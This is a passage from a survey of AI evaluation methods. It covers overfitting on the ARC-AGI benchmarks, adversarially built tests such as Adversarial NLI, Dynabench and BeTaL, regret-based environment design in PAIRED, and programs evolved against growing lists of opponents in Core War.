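*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC benchmarks, finds drops of 10–20% from public to private scores, but only 13 of the 66 papers it covers report both scores. Researchers who saw a large drop may have been less willing to publish it.

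*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. Its developers tuned a puzzle solver on the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. It scored 76.1% on those tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private set, and they take the 3-point gap as a sign of limited overfitting. The public score alone has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so the gap is consistent with no overfitting, but also with a loss of several points. The solver also scored 94.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, whose tasks had not influenced its design, although its language models may have been trained on them.

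ARC Prize (2026) reports that the developer of the third-placed entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest in June found that results on the public games did not reliably predict the contest ranking. The entry's framework could propose several moves and choose among them, but its best-scoring run had all of these extra features switched off.

#### Private tasks that resemble the public ones

A private test set from the same source as the public one can detect overfitting to the public items but not specialization to the distribution they share. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) argues that models have specialized in this way to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. A company can generate many similar puzzles, train a model on the solutions, and raise its private score without any private task leaking. As evidence, the report describes a test in which Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard code for colors, although its instructions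 mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code. This shows that the model knew the format, but how much that knowledge added to its score is unknown.

The foundation responded with ARC-AGI-3. It deliberately gave the private games mechanics that mostly don't appear in the public ones, so the private score measures how well an agent developed on the public games performs out of distribution.

The foundation also tested how well harnesses transfer between games. It hired researchers to build general harnesses around three public games, then tested these harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game, it scored 0% either way. The foundation concludes that performance on familiar games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones. But neither game was among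 the three that the harnesses targeted, so this example better supports the conclusion that transfer is unpredictable.

#### Scores near the ceiling

When *ARC-AGI-3* came out, the best model scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. In ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, GPT-6.2 scores 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the contest winner scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, up from 24.03% a year earlier, and that the best entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56%.

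Part of the improvement on the games comes from the harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on the semi-private games, with the model at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with a minimal harness that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 98.6% with one that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Both additions are useful for almost any long task, so this is a good example of a harness gain that holds on hidden tasks. The difference also means that a private score reflects the model and harness together.

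Even a hidden benchmark stops being useful once the top systems solve nearly all of it. A search that starts from a harness scoring 99% can gain at most one percentage point, which is too little to tell a better design from an overfitted one.

### Building tests from a system's failures

Adversarial tests avoid this ceiling by looking for tasks that a particular system gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020) used people to do this for language inference, in which a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it, or does neither. Data collection worked like this:

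1. A writer sees a passage and a target answer, such as "contradicts", and writes a statement to match.
2. The model answers immediately. If it is right, the writer tries again.
3. If it is wrong, other people check that the writer's answer is correct.
4. After enough examples, the researchers train a stronger model, partly on the new data, and start another round against it.

They ran three rounds. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned the approach into a public web platform that also covered question answering, sentiment and hate speech.

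The resulting tests are harder, but they can distort comparisons between systems. Suppose designs A and B each fail 10 of 100 ordinary tasks, with only two failures in common. On a test made from A's ten failures, A scores 0% and B scores 80%, although they are equally good. A test made from B's failures would reverse the result. In a search loop, a test built against the incumbent would favor almost any candidate that fails on different tasks.

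In *What Will It Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) make the related objection that a test built only from examples that a current model gets wrong can leave out essential skills the model already has. A later system could lose those skills without scoring any lower.

There is also some evidence that adversarial examples are narrow training data. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* that models trained on such examples usually did better on other adversarial sets but worse on varied tests from other sources.

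A few rounds may not be enough, because each round covers only the weaknesses of one model. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2022) tested this by running 20 rounds on a small set of passages. The resulting model made 26% fewer errors on an expert-written test than one trained on ordinary examples. Using so few passages made thorough coverage possible, so the result may not hold for broader tasks.

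The distortion is easier to avoid when evaluating evolved designs. A team can build the test against both the starting and the evolved design, or against several unrelated ones, and report results on ordinary tasks separately. It can also use adversarial tasks only to find faults, not to estimate how often the design will fail in use.

#### Tuning test difficulty for agents

Language models can now help make such tests. Dsouza and colleagues' method, BeTaL, starts from a template with adjustable settings, such as the number of passengers in an airline-booking task. The user chooses a target success rate for a particular agent. In each of ten rounds, a designer model proposes settings, a program generates tasks from them, the agent attempts the tasks, and the designer receives the gap between the agent's success rate and the target. The method keeps the settings that came closest. With a low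 target, it in effect searches for tasks that the agent usually fails.

Dsouza and colleagues ran it with three designer models against o4-mini, setting target success rates from 25% to 90%. The table shows the average distance from the target when GPT-5 was the designer.

| Task | Best round of the search (points) | Larger fresh set (points) | Random-search baseline, fresh set (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
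| Arithmetic | 5.8 | 9.0 | 13.1 |
| Spatial reasoning | 0.4 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Airline service | 5.3 | 13.2 | 21.3 |

BeTaL came closer than the baseline on all three tasks, although with only three repeats the error margins are wide. The distance grew from the first column to the second in eight of the nine combinations of designer and task, and the average rose from 4.7 points to 8.7. This growth is the same selection effect that inflates the scores of evolved designs, so a test tuned to one agent also needs a fresh check.

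BeTaL can vary only the settings that someone put in the template. If an airline agent fails when a customer changes their mind, and no setting controls whether customers do that, the search will never find the fault.

### Tasks that change with the agent

BeTaL tunes a test against a fixed agent, while other methods improve the agent and the tasks together. POET, for instance, evolves simulated walkers along with the terrain they cross. Choosing a reward for the task generator is difficult, because rewarding it only when the agent fails can produce impossible tasks, which teach the agent nothing. NAS-OoD had a similar problem and penalized its generator for unrecognizable images.

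PAIRED, which Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), solves this by adding a second agent. Its best-known experiment uses mazes:

1. A generator places the walls, the starting point and the goal.
2. The main agent and the second agent both try to solve the maze.
3. The method calculates regret, which is the second agent's score minus the main agent's.
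4. Training changes the generator and the second agent to increase regret, and the main agent to reduce it.

The invented scores below show which mazes the generator learns to make.

| Maze | Second agent | Main agent | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No route to the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight corridor | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Long route with dead ends | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The generator gets no reward for impossible or trivial mazes. Its reward is highest for mazes that the second agent has solved but the main agent can't yet solve. As the main agent improves, those mazes get harder. But if neither agent can solve some kind of maze, regret is also zero, so the generator gets no reward for producing it.

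Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on mazes designed by people. In the harder mazes, PAIRED's agents did better than agents trained on random mazes or against a generator trained only to make them fail. A later, simpler method in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Minqi Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) generated mazes at random and kept returning to those with high estimated regret. Its agents transferred better than PAIRED's, which matches the finding in architecture search that a well-used random baseline is hard to beat.

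Both methods train an agent's weights and do not change its architecture. The same loop could in principle evolve a harness, with regret measured between two harnesses running the same model.

### Programs evolved against changing opponents

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) evolved whole programs this way for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. The warriors share a circular memory of about 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. Any warrior can overwrite any cell, including another warrior's code, and a warrior dies when all its processes have hit an invalid instruction.

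Throughout each battle, the warriors still alive split the points equally. If two warriors fight and one dies halfway through, each earns 0.5 points in the first half and the survivor earns 1 more in the second, so it wins 1.5 to 0.5. This rewards warriors for surviving and for killing opponents early.

#### One fixed opponent

Kumar and colleagues first ran a separate search against each of 294 human-written warriors. In each of 1,000 steps, GPT-4.1 mini modified an existing warrior. The search kept the best warrior for each combination of number of processes started and amount of memory used, so that one early success could not displace every other approach.

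Of the human-written warriors, 96.3% could be beaten or tied by at least one evolved warrior, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average. The first figure makes the search look far better than any single warrior it produced, because it uses the best result from the whole collection against each opponent. The second shows how specialized the individual warriors were. The search still produced some general skill, since warriors that the model wrote without any search beat only 1.7%.

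#### A growing list of opponents

The main experiment changes the opponents in every round:

1. Start with one human-written warrior.
2. Evolve a new warrior to do well in battles that include it.
3. Add the winner to the list of opponents, and leave the older warriors unchanged.
4. Evolve the next warrior against the whole list, with the earlier winners as starting points.

They ran this from 96 starting warriors and tested the winners one-on-one against 317 human-written warriors. The average share of human-written warriors that a winner beat or tied rose over the rounds, though more and more slowly. One of the best winners, which Kumar and colleagues chose as an example, beat 80% and beat or tied 85%.

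Keeping the old opponents also reduced cycling, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A search that faces only the latest winner can go around such a cycle, changing without improving. Testing each new warrior against up to ten earlier winners produced 77% fewer cycles than testing it against only the latest one. But breadth increased even when the latest winner was the only opponent, so it does not require a long list of opponents.

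It is less clear that the changing opponents caused the increase. Later warriors build on earlier winners, so they also come from a much longer search. A fair test would compare them with warriors evolved with the same total effort against one fixed opponent, and with others evolved with that effort against a fixed group of varied opponents. The comparison with the varied group would matter more, because variety alone might be enough to cause the increase, as Xu and colleagues' results on the Combat game suggest.

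Warriors from runs with different starting points also increasingly won and lost against the same opponents, though their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to different species evolving eyes independently. The similarity suggests that there is a generally good way to play, but it may also mean that separate runs share the same weaknesses. If so, a single new opponent could beat every warrior in a group evolved as backups for one another.

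They also tried to predict a warrior's breadth, meaning how many human-written warriors it could beat or tie, without running any battles. A linear model that used only a numerical summary of each warrior's code explained 46% of the variation in breadth. Such a model could help screen out narrow candidates with little compute. But a search that selected for the prediction itself would probably find warriors that score well on it without being broad.

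### Shifts that nobody generated

The human-written warriors are an out-of-distribution test, because most of the opponents in the later rounds came from the search. PAIRED's hand-designed mazes are another. In both cases, the ability to handle varied generated challenges carried over to human-made ones.

Both shifts are limited, however. The generator could have produced the hand-designed mazes, since they use the same walls and goals, and the search could in principle have produced any of the human warriors. The rules, available actions and scoring stayed the same. Results have been worse on tasks outside what the generator can produce. The NAS-OoD design chosen to withstand new backgrounds in vehicle photographs did worse at recognizing fingerprints than an ordinary hand-designed network.

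Generated tasks for an agent would likewise vary only in the ways their designers thought to make adjustable. Varying the number of files in a coding task may prepare a harness for larger projects, but there is little reason to expect it to help when a tool starts returning errors in a new format. Researchers could measure this limit with little compute in Core War by running warriors from early and late rounds in a memory of a different size, or with one instruction redefined. No opponent in the search could have made either change.
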